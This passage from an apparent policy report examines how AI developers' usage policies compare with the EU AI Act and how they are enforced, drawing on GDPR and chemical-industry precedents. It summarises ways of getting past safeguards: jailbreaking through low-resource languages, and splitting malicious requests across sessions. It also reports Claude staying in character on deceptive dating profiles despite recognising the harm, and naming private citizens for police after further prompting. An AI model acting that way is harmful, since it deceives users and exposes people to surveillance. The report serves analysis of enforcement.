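4. Who can change the rules or cut off access, a question that the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models made pressing for buyers?
5. What happens when buyers can choose products with fewer conditions, such as open-weight models, which they can download and run without the developer's servers?
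6. Do contract rules lead to local law, by giving legislators a model and companies a reason to accept it, or do they take its place?

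## Do customers in every country get the same rules? Evidence from data protection

OpenAI and Microsoft each publish one list of banned AI uses for customers everywhere. Both lists now closely follow European law, even for customers that law does not cover. The longer record of data protection is less encouraging. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, many companies gave Europeans different protections from everyone else. Whether customers everywhere get the same rules depends heavily on *divisibility*, meaning how cheaply a supplier can offer different versions or terms in different countries.

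### The European list beside the worldwide terms

Article 5 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans a short list of AI practices. The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Most have several conditions, and a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The table compares the eight bans with OpenAI's policy of November 2026 and version 2.0 of Microsoft's code.

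| Practice | Article 5 | OpenAI, worldwide | Microsoft, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Banned if the score leads to treatment that is disproportionate or in an unrelated setting | Broader: any classification by social behaviour or personal traits | Broader: includes "predictive profiling" that leads to unfavourable treatment |
| Inferring emotions | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Same places, same exceptions | Broader: banned in every setting |
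| Predicting crime | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality | Same | Same, including the Act's exception for tools that support a human assessment |
| Biometric categorisation | Banned for inferring race, religion, sexual orientation and a few other traits | Part of a general ban on inferring sensitive attributes | Same traits, same exception for lawfully acquired data |
| Face databases | Banned if built by untargeted scraping | Broader: banned without consent, however built | Same |
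| Live biometric identification in public | Banned for police, with exceptions | Broader: banned for everyone | Banned without consent; police may not use it on mobile cameras |
| Manipulation | Banned if it distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm | Broader and less precise | Narrower for subliminal techniques: requires intent and actual harm |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Banned if it distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm | Broader and less precise | Same |

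The worldwide terms are broader than the Act more often than they are narrower. Suppose a call centre in Accra uses an OpenAI model to read its staff's chat logs and mark who sounds frustrated. The Act would probably allow this in Berlin, because the German regulator limits the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. OpenAI's clause has no such limit, so read literally it forbids the practice in both cities.

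Anthropic's social scoring ban is narrower than Article 5 of the EU AI Act in one respect, because it makes an exception for notice or consent. A lender in Accra could therefore comply with Anthropic's policy while using a score that would be illegal in Europe.

Customers outside Europe also lack the law that backs the list. A company that breaches Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A Ghanaian company that breaches OpenAI's equivalent mainly risks losing its account. This difference had mattered little by early 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported then that no regulator had announced any enforcement of the bans, although authorities had had the power to act since August 2025.

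The same wording can also produce different rules in different countries. OpenAI bars customers from building tools that give others tailored advice "that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is involved. In a country that does not license financial advisers, this clause does not apply to a tool that gives financial advice. Microsoft's ban on "unlawful" tracking also depends on local law, but its separate ban on tracking people without their consent does not.

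A customer's choice of supplier may well affect the rules it gets more than its country does. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025 and found that they varied substantially in how strict and specific they were. Two lenders in Accra could therefore be working under quite different rules if they used different suppliers.

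### Copying or coincidence

A company might ban emotion recognition at work because European law does, or because it doubts that the technology works. The wording and dates of the clauses help to distinguish between these reasons.

Microsoft's code of conduct is the clearest case of copying from the EU AI Act. Its ban on predicting crime from profiling repeats the Act's exception for human assessments based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". It also lists the traits that customers may not infer from biometric data in the Act's order, with trade union membership before religious belief. The GDPR has a similar list but puts trade union membership after religion, so the Act is the likelier source.

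The dates fit as well. In November 2024, Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* already banned social scoring, emotion inference and biometric categorisation, but did not mention crime prediction or the scraping of faces. Microsoft had added both by April 2025, two months after Article 5 began to apply.

Microsoft has also linked its contract terms to the EU's AI Act. In *Innovating in line with the European Union's AI Act*, published in January 2025, the company explained that it had updated its contracts to make clear that customers could not engage in prohibited practices, such as social scoring. It also surveyed its engineering teams to find products that might involve a banned practice, and began writing guidance for its sales staff. According to Microsoft's *Innovate with AI while complying with the EU AI Act*, the prohibited practices are now part of a company-wide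 policy that employees must consult before they develop or deploy an AI system. These internal changes could matter more to importing countries than the contract clauses, because they affect what Microsoft builds.

Anthropic's policy of 6 June 2024 banned social scoring, emotion recognition, predictive policing and biometric categorisation about eight months before Article 5 of the EU AI Act applied. EU legislators had already agreed the Act's text and signed it a week later. Anthropic did not mention the Act in its policy, but it listed the biometric traits in the same order as the Act. Its ban on scoring people's "trustworthiness" also repeats a word that legislators dropped from the European Commission's 2021 draft.

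The evidence on OpenAI is more circumstantial. According to its changelog, the company updated its policies on 29 January 2025, four days before Article 5 applied, "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws". On 29 October 2025 it introduced a single set of policies for all its products, which included the clauses on scoring, emotions, crime prediction and faces. The emotion clause has the Act's two settings and its two exceptions. The clause on face databases refers to "data subject consent", using the GDPR's term for the person whom the data describe. A company would be unlikely to arrive at all of this independently of EU law, but OpenAI has not explained its worldwide clauses as Microsoft has.

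European officials also gave suppliers a reason to put the bans in their contracts. In its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published two days after the bans began to apply, the European Commission expects companies that provide AI systems to exclude prohibited practices in their terms of use. But a supplier could have met that expectation with terms that applied only to European customers.

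Other bans owe little to the Act. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the emotion-reading features of its face analysis service, and its current ban on emotion recognition goes well beyond the workplaces and schools that the Act covers. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended Article 5 to ban the generation of intimate images of people without their consent and of child sexual abuse material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes that these bans have applied since 2 December 2026, but both OpenAI and Microsoft had prohibited such material long before. EU legislators also list "usage restrictions", alongside filters and training a model to refuse, among the safeguards that a provider can use to comply, so a clause that began as private policy can now help a company show that it obeys European law.

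Bans have spread, although Siegmann and Anderljung expected them to travel less well than other duties. They reasoned that a company can simply keep a banned product out of Europe, but that applies better to products than to contract clauses. OpenAI and Microsoft sell general models, and presumably very few of their customers wanted them for social scoring, so the companies gave up little by banning it in Ghana too.

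### Where the rules do differ

OpenAI publishes separate guidance for Europe. *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* lists the Article 5 bans for customers "located or established in the EU". In its newer guidance, *EU AI Act*, the company tells customers to avoid these practices "where the EU AI Act applies". The newer phrase is more accurate, because the Act also covers a company in Accra if people in the EU use its system's output.

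This is mostly not a stricter rule for Europeans. In the European guidance, OpenAI lists cases in which police may lawfully identify people in public in real time, such as a search for a missing person. Its worldwide policy has no such exceptions. OpenAI does give EU customers more help, by letting them request model documentation through a dedicated form. Some of what it does for Europe is also available to everyone else. The Act requires OpenAI to publish summaries of its training content, and anyone in Ghana can read them.

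European consumers also have their own contract, OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*. OpenAI may also negotiate exceptions to some of its bans with individual partners, and it confirmed in *We're updating our Usage Policies* that express permissions in existing agreements would survive the November 2026 changes. These exceptions depend on the customer rather than its country, but a small lender in Accra is less likely to get one than some other customers.

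Microsoft's ban on facial recognition for state and local police in the United States gives Americans more protection than people in other countries. Under a separate worldwide ban, a police force in Ghana may not use face recognition on officers' body cameras, but it could, in principle, ask Microsoft to approve other uses, which a police department in Ohio could not do. Microsoft first refused to sell the technology to American police in June 2020, under public pressure in the United States during the protests over the murder of George Floyd.

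Another of Microsoft's clauses applies differently depending on the quality of a country's courts. Customers may not infer sensitive information about people without their explicit consent, unless the customers are police, government bodies or courts acting lawfully, under judicial oversight and in a jurisdiction with "a fair and independent judiciary". The code does not list such jurisdictions, and Microsoft interprets the code, so an American company may have to judge whether Ghana's courts are fair and independent.

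Suppliers also treat countries differently by holding products back from some of them. People in Ghana could use Anthropic's consumer chatbot in 2023, but people in the EU could not until May 2024. Google released its chatbot Bard in more than 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information. Meta withheld rights to the image-reading models of Llama 3.2, released in 2024, from people living in the EU and companies based there. In these cases strict European rules delayed the product in Europe without raising the standard elsewhere.

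Italy's dispute with OpenAI had more mixed results. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. To return a month later, it added an age check for new Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. Days earlier it had given users everywhere a setting that kept their chats out of training, but its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told Reuters that the setting did not result from the Italian ban. If she was right, users in Accra gained nothing from Italy's dispute with OpenAI.

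### How the GDPR travels by contract

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a binding contract between a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, and any *processor* that handles the data on its behalf. The contract must go well beyond bans and require the processor to follow the controller's documented instructions, keep the data secure, help answer requests from the people the data describe, delete or return the data when the work ends, and allow audits. A processor that hires a subcontractor must impose the same data protection duties on it and remains liable to the controller for the subcontractor's failures. AI usage policies also pass from one customer to the next, but the supplier decides what they contain.

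A further contract covers data that leaves Europe. Where the EU has not recognised a country's privacy law as adequate, a European company can still send personal data there if both sides sign the European Commission's *standard contractual clauses*. The parties may add to the current version, from June 2021, but may not weaken it. For most transfers, the clauses have these effects:

- **Third-party rights.** The people whose data the exporter sends can enforce most of the clauses against both companies, although they signed nothing.
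- **Courts.** The law of an EU member state governs the contract, and individuals can sue in the member state where they live.
- **A regulator.** The importer submits to the authority of an EU data protection regulator. It has to answer the regulator's questions, accept its audits and carry out its decisions.
- **Government access.** If a public authority demands the data, the importer has to tell the exporter where the law allows, and challenge a demand that it has good reason to think unlawful.

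If a company in Accra that runs payroll for a Dutch firm leaks the employees' salaries, a Dutch employee could sue it in the Netherlands, and the Dutch regulator could demand an audit. The loan applicant in Accra has no such claim against anyone under Anthropic's or Microsoft's policies. Contracts can therefore subject a company to foreign lawsuits and a foreign regulator's supervision, even though its own country's legislature had no part in them. These contracts do so because European legislators required it, and the clauses protect people whose data comes from Europe, not the payroll company's Ghanaian clients.

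Ghanaians may gain a little when data travels the other way. If a cloud company's European subsidiary processes the lender's records, the subsidiary must meet the GDPR's duties for processors, including keeping data secure. Sending the records back to Accra requires a lighter version of the clauses, under which the lender doesn't have to submit to a European regulator.

Beyond these cases, companies can choose whether to extend the GDPR to everyone, and in 2018 Microsoft and Facebook chose differently. Microsoft gave its business customers worldwide the contractual commitments that the GDPR requires of processors, and offered consumers everywhere the rights to see, correct and delete their data. Facebook told Reuters that it would move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish subsidiary to its American parent, which would put them outside the GDPR.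 Facebook said it would offer the same privacy controls everywhere, but a user in Ghana who thought it had broken its promises could no longer complain to the Irish regulator.

### What companies did after the GDPR

Researchers have tested whether one of these choices was typical. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter (2022) asked whether American online services extended the GDPR's protections to Americans because a single standard was cheaper. The "California effect" is an older name for the spread of one jurisdiction's strict rules, after the state's car emission limits. He found that the services' privacy policies often treated EU and US users differently, which suggests that a single standard would have saved many of them little. In *Filling the Void*, Davis and Marotta-Wurgler (2024) saw more influence and concluded that EU law had spilled over into the privacy policies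 that American companies offer Americans.

A company can easily add a section for Europeans to its privacy policy. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, looked instead at how websites worked. They followed more than 110,000 sites from twelve months before the GDPR took effect to six months after, and recorded each site's requests to outside companies, such as advertising networks and analytics services. Much of the tracking on the web happens through these requests. Sites cut them substantially, including sites that the GDPR did not bind.

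The two findings are compatible. A site owner who removes a tracker from a page usually removes it for every visitor, because showing Europeans a different page takes extra work. Some owners outside Europe may also have been unsure whether the law covered them, or expected similar rules at home. Users outside Europe got the product changes but often not the written promises.

The spillover may not have lasted. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 leading websites and found that their use of outside technology companies for EU visitors fell by 15 per cent in the week after the GDPR took effect. The drop had disappeared by the end of 2018, except among advertising companies, which regulators were watching most closely. If European sites resumed using outside companies where regulators were paying less attention, sites beyond the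 law's reach had even less reason to keep their use down.

Both teams also found that smaller technology companies lost more business than the largest ones, and Peukert and colleagues found that Google increased its share of important markets such as advertising and analytics. Strict rules from abroad can therefore leave importing countries more dependent on the biggest foreign suppliers, which is the worry behind the third view.

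Some publishers withheld their sites from Europe, as Google and Meta later did with AI products. South (2018) reported in Nieman Lab that more than 1,000 American news sites were still unavailable in Europe two months after the GDPR took effect. For a local newspaper in Illinois, European readers weren't worth the cost of compliance. Bradford's condition of market size fails in such cases, and it would fail far more often for a country the size of Ghana.

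### Which AI duties are cheap to vary

The same difference between text and product runs through AI contracts. The written terms are the cheapest part to vary. For a clause such as Anthropic's human review rule, the costs in Siegmann and Anderljung's inequality almost disappear. A second text needs only a few days of a lawyer's time, and the supplier's own running costs hardly change, because the lender pays for the loan officers. What remains is a comparison between the revenue from the strict text, $R_s$, and from the looser one, $R_l$:

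$$R_s > R_l$$

A supplier that cares only about profit will keep a strict clause everywhere only if the clause brings in more revenue than it drives away. The lab in the earlier example kept its strict version, which brought in $3 million less a year, because a second version would have cost it even more. When the versions differ only in a clause, keeping a single version brings no such saving, so a strict clause that reduces revenue also reduces profit.

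Filters, the automatic checks on what goes into a model and what comes out, take somewhat more work to vary. But suppliers have already built most of what they would need, since Microsoft and Anthropic both adjust their filters for approved customers. A supplier that can do this for one customer could do it for a country. Testing each version properly would take more work than changing the filters.

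The same filter or training can also protect people unequally. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent in English. Models have changed a lot since then, but a safeguard that a lab tests mainly in English may still work less well for a user who types in Twi.

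Training is the most expensive thing to vary by country. If a lab trains a model to refuse to help with weapons, it will refuse wherever it is sold. A version without those refusals would need its own training, testing and servers. Adjusting a copy of a finished model costs far less than building one from scratch, so a second version is possible, but few national markets would justify the effort. Training a model to refuse is therefore similar to removing a tracker from a web page for all visitors.

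The lender's duties are therefore the least secure. Human review, notice to the applicant and continuous testing all depend on written terms, which a supplier could relax for Ghana without changing the model. The protections that would be hardest to remove, such as refusals on weapons, matter much less to a loan applicant.

Small countries have the advantage that suppliers are unlikely to write special terms for markets that bring in little money, so Ghana will probably get the terms of a larger market. But the supplier chooses which market, as Facebook did when it moved its African users from Irish to American terms.

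Besides their reputation, suppliers have reasons the inequality leaves out for using the same contract text everywhere. Many of their customers operate in several countries and want one set of rules. A cloud company also often can't tell whether an app built in Accra has users in France, and with a worldwide ban it doesn't need to find out.

A less flattering explanation is that suppliers lose few customers over strict terms because the customers do not expect anyone to check. A lender that doubts Anthropic will ever ask about its loan officers has no reason to look for a supplier with looser terms. $R_s$ is then about as large as $R_l$, and the supplier can keep the same strict clause in its contracts from Berlin to Accra at almost no cost.

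## Are the rules enforced? Evidence from the chemical industry

A lender that expects no checks can sign a strict clause and ignore it. Enforcement therefore depends on how much suppliers can see, and on whether they act when a breach harms a borrower rather than themselves. AI companies have published figures on this for only a few years, but the chemical industry has passed safety duties from makers to users for decades. Some of those duties are laws backed by inspectors. Others began as the industry's own promise, and researchers have measured the effect of that promise.

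### How a supplier finds a breach

Most of the checking is automatic. Suppliers use *classifiers*, programs that each recognise one kind of content, such as malware or instructions for explosives. When a classifier finds a likely breach, the system can block the answer or flag the account. Anthropic notes in its policy that a block does not by itself mean the customer broke a rule.

Human investigators take over when the pattern of activity matters more than any single message. According to *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic gets leads from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then review the activity, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the classifiers. Suppliers also screen customers by location, ownership and, for sensitive capabilities, intended use.

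Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes a case from Kenya. Someone had Claude write political posts in batches of 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. Anthropic investigated and removed the account after OpenAI passed on a tip about similar activity by repeat offenders on its platform. Anthropic's own systems had not raised the alarm. Both companies are American, and no Kenyan body wrote the rules they enforced on political messaging in Kenya.

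### What a supplier cannot see

Even a supplier that reads every message can miss what the messages are for. The operators of a group of dating apps aimed at Americans used Claude to play thousands of fake people, who sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Claude ran about three in four of the profiles users saw, and gig workers who could appear on video calls ran the rest. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed that people were paying to talk to a machine they took for a person. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

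Customers can also hide their purpose by splitting up the work. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of spying tools, but the safeguards did less well when the developer broke the job into small, harmless-looking pieces across many sessions. A group in northern Yemen split up its work the same way while writing guidance software for rockets.

An investigator needs stored records to piece such work together, and these may not exist. Labs offer some business customers *zero data retention*, which means the lab doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Banks and hospitals have good privacy reasons to want it. Classifiers can still check messages as they pass, but nobody can later compare a month of sessions.

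The model may also run where the lab cannot monitor it. Amazon designed Bedrock, its service for hosted models, so that labs do not receive customers' prompts, which leaves most of the monitoring to Amazon. Google sells a version of Gemini that runs on machines in the customer's own building, offline if the customer prefers. The Ghanaian lender is easier to monitor because Anthropic itself operates Claude in Foundry.

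In Mali, a consultant who was probably working with the state intelligence service used Claude to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local machines with other models. When Anthropic closed the consultant's account, it ended the engineering help but not the surveillance. (Whether a contract can restrain a government that is itself the customer is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

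Misuse by a customer's own customers is even harder to detect. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) points out that a cloud company may host models from many labs, each with its own policy, and would need separate tools to enforce each one. The paper found little evidence that cloud companies had built these tools. A customer may also lie to its users about which model they are using. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its users to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic's policy formally applied to those users, but they had no way of knowing they were using Claude.

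Classifiers can't detect a breach of the lender's duties of review and notice, because the lender carries out those duties after Claude has answered. Anthropic could learn of a breach only from a complaint, a visit, or a request for the lender's records.

### What the enforcement records show

Klyman's study shows that people outside the companies knew little in 2024 about how developers enforced their policies, because developers rarely disclosed it. He compared the policies of 30 developers, 19 of them American, and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, OpenAI's had 46, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six. All 30 prohibited illegal content, but only seven explicitly banned content related to weapons.

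A long list of bans is poor evidence of strict enforcement. In the study, developers that let people download their models listed an average of 24.5 bans, compared with 20 for those that kept their models on their own servers. Klyman suggested this may be partly because developers of downloadable models often can't enforce their policies against individuals, so a longer list puts little burden on them.

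Klyman did not expect the policies to change individual users' behaviour much, but he thought business customers would probably comply because their lawyers avoid risk. That may well be true of a bank in Accra with a legal department. A loan app run by six people is more like an individual user.

Anthropic has since published totals every six months, beginning with Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

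| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but the totals are hard to interpret because Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) does not break them down by country or by the rule broken. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported country as a ground for a ban, alongside repeated breaches of the usage policy. The totals therefore count a student who signed up from the wrong country the same as a criminal who wrote malware. Networks of fake accounts probably explain much of the rise, since banning one operator can mean banning thousands of accounts.

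Appeals also succeeded more often. Anthropic overturned about 3 per cent of the bans that users appealed in the second half of 2025 and about 11 per cent (42,000 bans) in the first half of 2026. Either it made more mistakes or it reviewed appeals more generously.

The individual cases are more informative. Those in Anthropic's September 2026 report fall into seven areas: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and *distillation* (training a model on another model's answers). Several concern people in countries that import AI, and they also show where a ban stops being useful.

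| Country | What the customer did with Claude | What a ban could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Wrote political posts disguised as public opinion | Posts already online |
| Mali | Designed a system to monitor 25 million SIM cards | The system, which runs on local models |
| United Arab Emirates | Ran a campaign with about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front charity | Accounts on other companies' platforms |
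| Iran | Built surveillance tools for security agencies, through 16 accounts | A browser extension already harvesting identities |
| Yemen | Wrote guidance software for rockets and missiles | A simulation toolkit that works offline |

Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly". In one of the Chinese cases, Claude refused to produce a report on people the police wanted to control, but complied after further prompting and named ten private citizens. In another, it complied over many sessions without any intervention.

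These cases are strong evidence that Anthropic looks for serious misuse and acts on it, including against well-resourced states. OpenAI does similar work. Its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, counted more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. But Anthropic's seven areas do not include human review or notice to the people affected. The public record contains no examples of breaches of the clauses that protect a borrower, only totals that may or may not include them.

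A supplier discloses more where the law demands it. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges Anthropic to publish reports on content moderation, enforcement and complaints for certain features of its consumer service, including its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Enforcement of usage policies is mostly voluntary. Klyman noted that the EU AI Act requires general-purpose model providers to disclose their usage policies but not to enforce them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, however, require providers to act against illegal use by warning users, limiting their access or cutting them off.

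### Safeguards in other languages

Newer work on safeguards outside English has found less extreme results than the 2023 experiment with Zulu and Scots Gaelic. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), government testers from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and several other countries gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the safeguards. How well the safeguards worked varied by language and type of harm.

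The testers also found that automatic grading was sometimes unreliable. They compared an AI model's verdicts on the answers with those of human reviewers, and the agreement varied. Labs rely heavily on AI judges to test their own models, so if a judge is weak in Kiswahili, a lab could miss a gap in that language. The same is probably true of Twi, which the exercise did not include.

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the field concentrated on English, with little study of even widely spoken languages that have plenty of training data. Anthropic's investigators find misuse in Persian, Chinese and Arabic, but these languages have many users and are spoken in countries whose governments American investigators watch closely. A fraud in Twi would attract less attention.

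### Would the terms hold up in court?

A supplier could sue a customer that breaks its terms. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that no AI developer had yet sought damages or a court order for this, although users routinely broke the terms. Account suspensions were the only sanction they found. They doubted that many of the terms were enforceable. Copyright probably doesn't protect a model's files or its answers, so it is unclear what the developer is licensing. American copyright law may also prevent developers from getting the same control through contracts. Henderson and Lemley thought bans on building a competing model were even less likely to be enforceable than bans on harmful uses.

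The problem is worst for models that people download. Klyman cites an argument that these licences neither oblige a user to enforce the restrictions against the next user nor give the developer a claim against that next user. The Ghanaian lender, by contrast, pays for a service, and Anthropic can close its account without first winning an American judgment and getting a court in Accra to recognise it.

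A lawsuit by Anthropic would do little for the borrower. Damages for breach of contract usually compensate the claimant for its own loss, and Anthropic loses almost nothing when a lender refuses someone a loan without the required review.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislation than private terms separate good uses of AI from bad ones, and they warn policymakers not to rely on untested terms. They accept that developers would then have fewer tools against harmful use. This drawback is greater for a country with no AI law than for the United States, because there may be no statute to apply when the contract fails.

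### A hard test: keeping out Chinese-owned companies

Suppliers have strong reasons to enforce their supported-regions policies, including pressure from the American government and fear of competitors, so enforcement should work here if it works anywhere. But when Anthropic tightened its ownership rule in September 2025, it said that companies from unsupported countries had kept getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere.

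In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and both sellers confirmed it. All three parents are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it accuses of ties to the Chinese military, though Alibaba is contesting its listing in court. Constantin (2026) stressed in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that the sales were legal. American export controls target particular companies and places, and Singapore is not restricted, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026).

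The sales did not break OpenAI's rules either. The company blocks direct access from mainland China but sells to some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can monitor them, because "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". The month before, it had cut off users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation and told the American authorities, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). Google also sold in Hong Kong and Singapore, and conceded that customers can easily get around geographic limits.

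Anthropic's stricter ban was no easier to enforce. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, reported that the financial company Ant Group and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had reached Claude through overseas entities, cloud services and VPNs, which hide a user's location. *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, in the Free Press Journal, names Microsoft's Azure as one of those cloud services. Anthropic began closing these routes that summer and admitted that the ban was hard to police.

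In September, Anthropic reported more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 that it attributed to Alibaba, which was using Claude's answers to train its own models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fake accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Sellers of illicit access had opened accounts with false identities and stolen cards.

OpenAI's approach has some merit, because a supplier that sells openly to a Singapore subsidiary knows who the customer is and can suspend it. Anthropic first had to work out who was behind thousands of accounts. But OpenAI also suspected Alibaba of distillation, so open sales didn't prevent the abuse. Anthropic's ban at least made large-scale access more expensive and less reliable.

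Stricter checks also affect people who have done nothing wrong. In November 2026, some users said Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified their identity with a Chinese passport, while others with Chinese passports kept theirs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*.

Anthropic identified the companies behind the fake accounts, counted their requests and built new defences against them. The rule it was enforcing protects its own technology and matches its home government's concerns. No lab has reported a comparable effort to find out whether customers tell people that AI helped to decide their case. The second and third views set out earlier would both predict this difference.

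### Duties that follow a chemical

The EU's REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), in force since 2007, shows what a supply chain can do when the law requires each company in it to pass on safety duties. Under its "no data, no market" principle, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit data on its hazards and uses.

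A German company that makes a hazardous solvent and sells it to a paint maker must supply a *safety data sheet*, a standard-format document covering hazards, safe handling, protective equipment and what to do in an accident. For larger quantities, it also attaches an *exposure scenario*, which sets out the conditions for each safe use, such as the ventilation a workshop needs. The paint maker has to apply those measures and provide a safety data sheet when it sells its own hazardous paints to a car repair shop.

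If the paint maker wants to use the solvent in a way that the sheet doesn't cover, it can ask the supplier to assess that use and add it, find another supplier, or do its own assessment, which it normally has to report to the agency. A paint maker that learns of a new hazard must tell its supplier. Workers have a right to see the information about the substances they handle. Consumers can ask whether a product contains more than a small amount of certain very dangerous substances, and the supplier must answer within 45 days.

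AI contracts have copied only the downward half of this system. Anthropic asks users to report outputs that seem biased or harmful, but a lender that notices Claude rejecting too many women's loan applications does not have to tell anyone. Applicants are entitled to know only that the lender used AI. The equivalent of an exposure scenario would be a document from Anthropic showing how well Claude judges creditworthiness in Ghana and under what conditions a lender can rely on it.

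National inspectors enforce REACH, and each member state sets its own penalties. Even so, when inspectors across Europe checked safety data sheets in a joint campaign in 2023, about a third were deficient. The public knows this failure rate because officials inspected the sheets, but nobody has a comparable figure for human review of AI decisions.

### An industry that checked itself

Chemical companies also tried to regulate themselves. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked toxic gas and killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole industry. Canadian producers started a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988. The association's members had to commit to codes of practice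 on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. At first they reported on their own progress, with no outside auditor.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the commitment made a difference. They used 1987 to 1996 data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry, and compared members of the association with other chemical companies. Members improved no faster than non-members, and there were signs that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

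Later research found that the programme reduced accidents but not pollution. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that between 1988 and 2001 members' plants released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants owned by non-members. A companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69 per cent. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. AI suppliers similarly have more reason to pursue hacking and distillation, which harm them directly, than a breach that harms only a borrower.

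The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, changed the programme in the 2000s. Members could no longer declare their own compliance and had to have independent auditors certify their management systems as a condition of membership. The council also began publishing members' results on safety and emissions, so outsiders could compare companies. The auditors certify that a company has a working system for managing its risks, but not that it has cut its pollution to any particular level. The effect on emissions is also hard to isolate, because all members had to comply and American plants were getting cleaner anyway.

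A similar requirement for AI would be fairly easy to write. Anthropic could ask lenders above a certain size for a yearly report from a local auditor, who would take a sample of refused loans and check that a qualified officer had reviewed each one. This would cover the part of the process that classifiers can't monitor. But the lender would have to pay for the audit, and it could switch to another supplier unless other labs asked for the same report.

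AI suppliers do have one advantage over the trade association, which depended on its members' fees and was reluctant to expel them. A lab can close a customer's account in minutes. It also depends on its customers' fees, but it loses little by closing one small account, so it may treat a small lender more strictly than a large bank.

### Exports that the importing state can refuse

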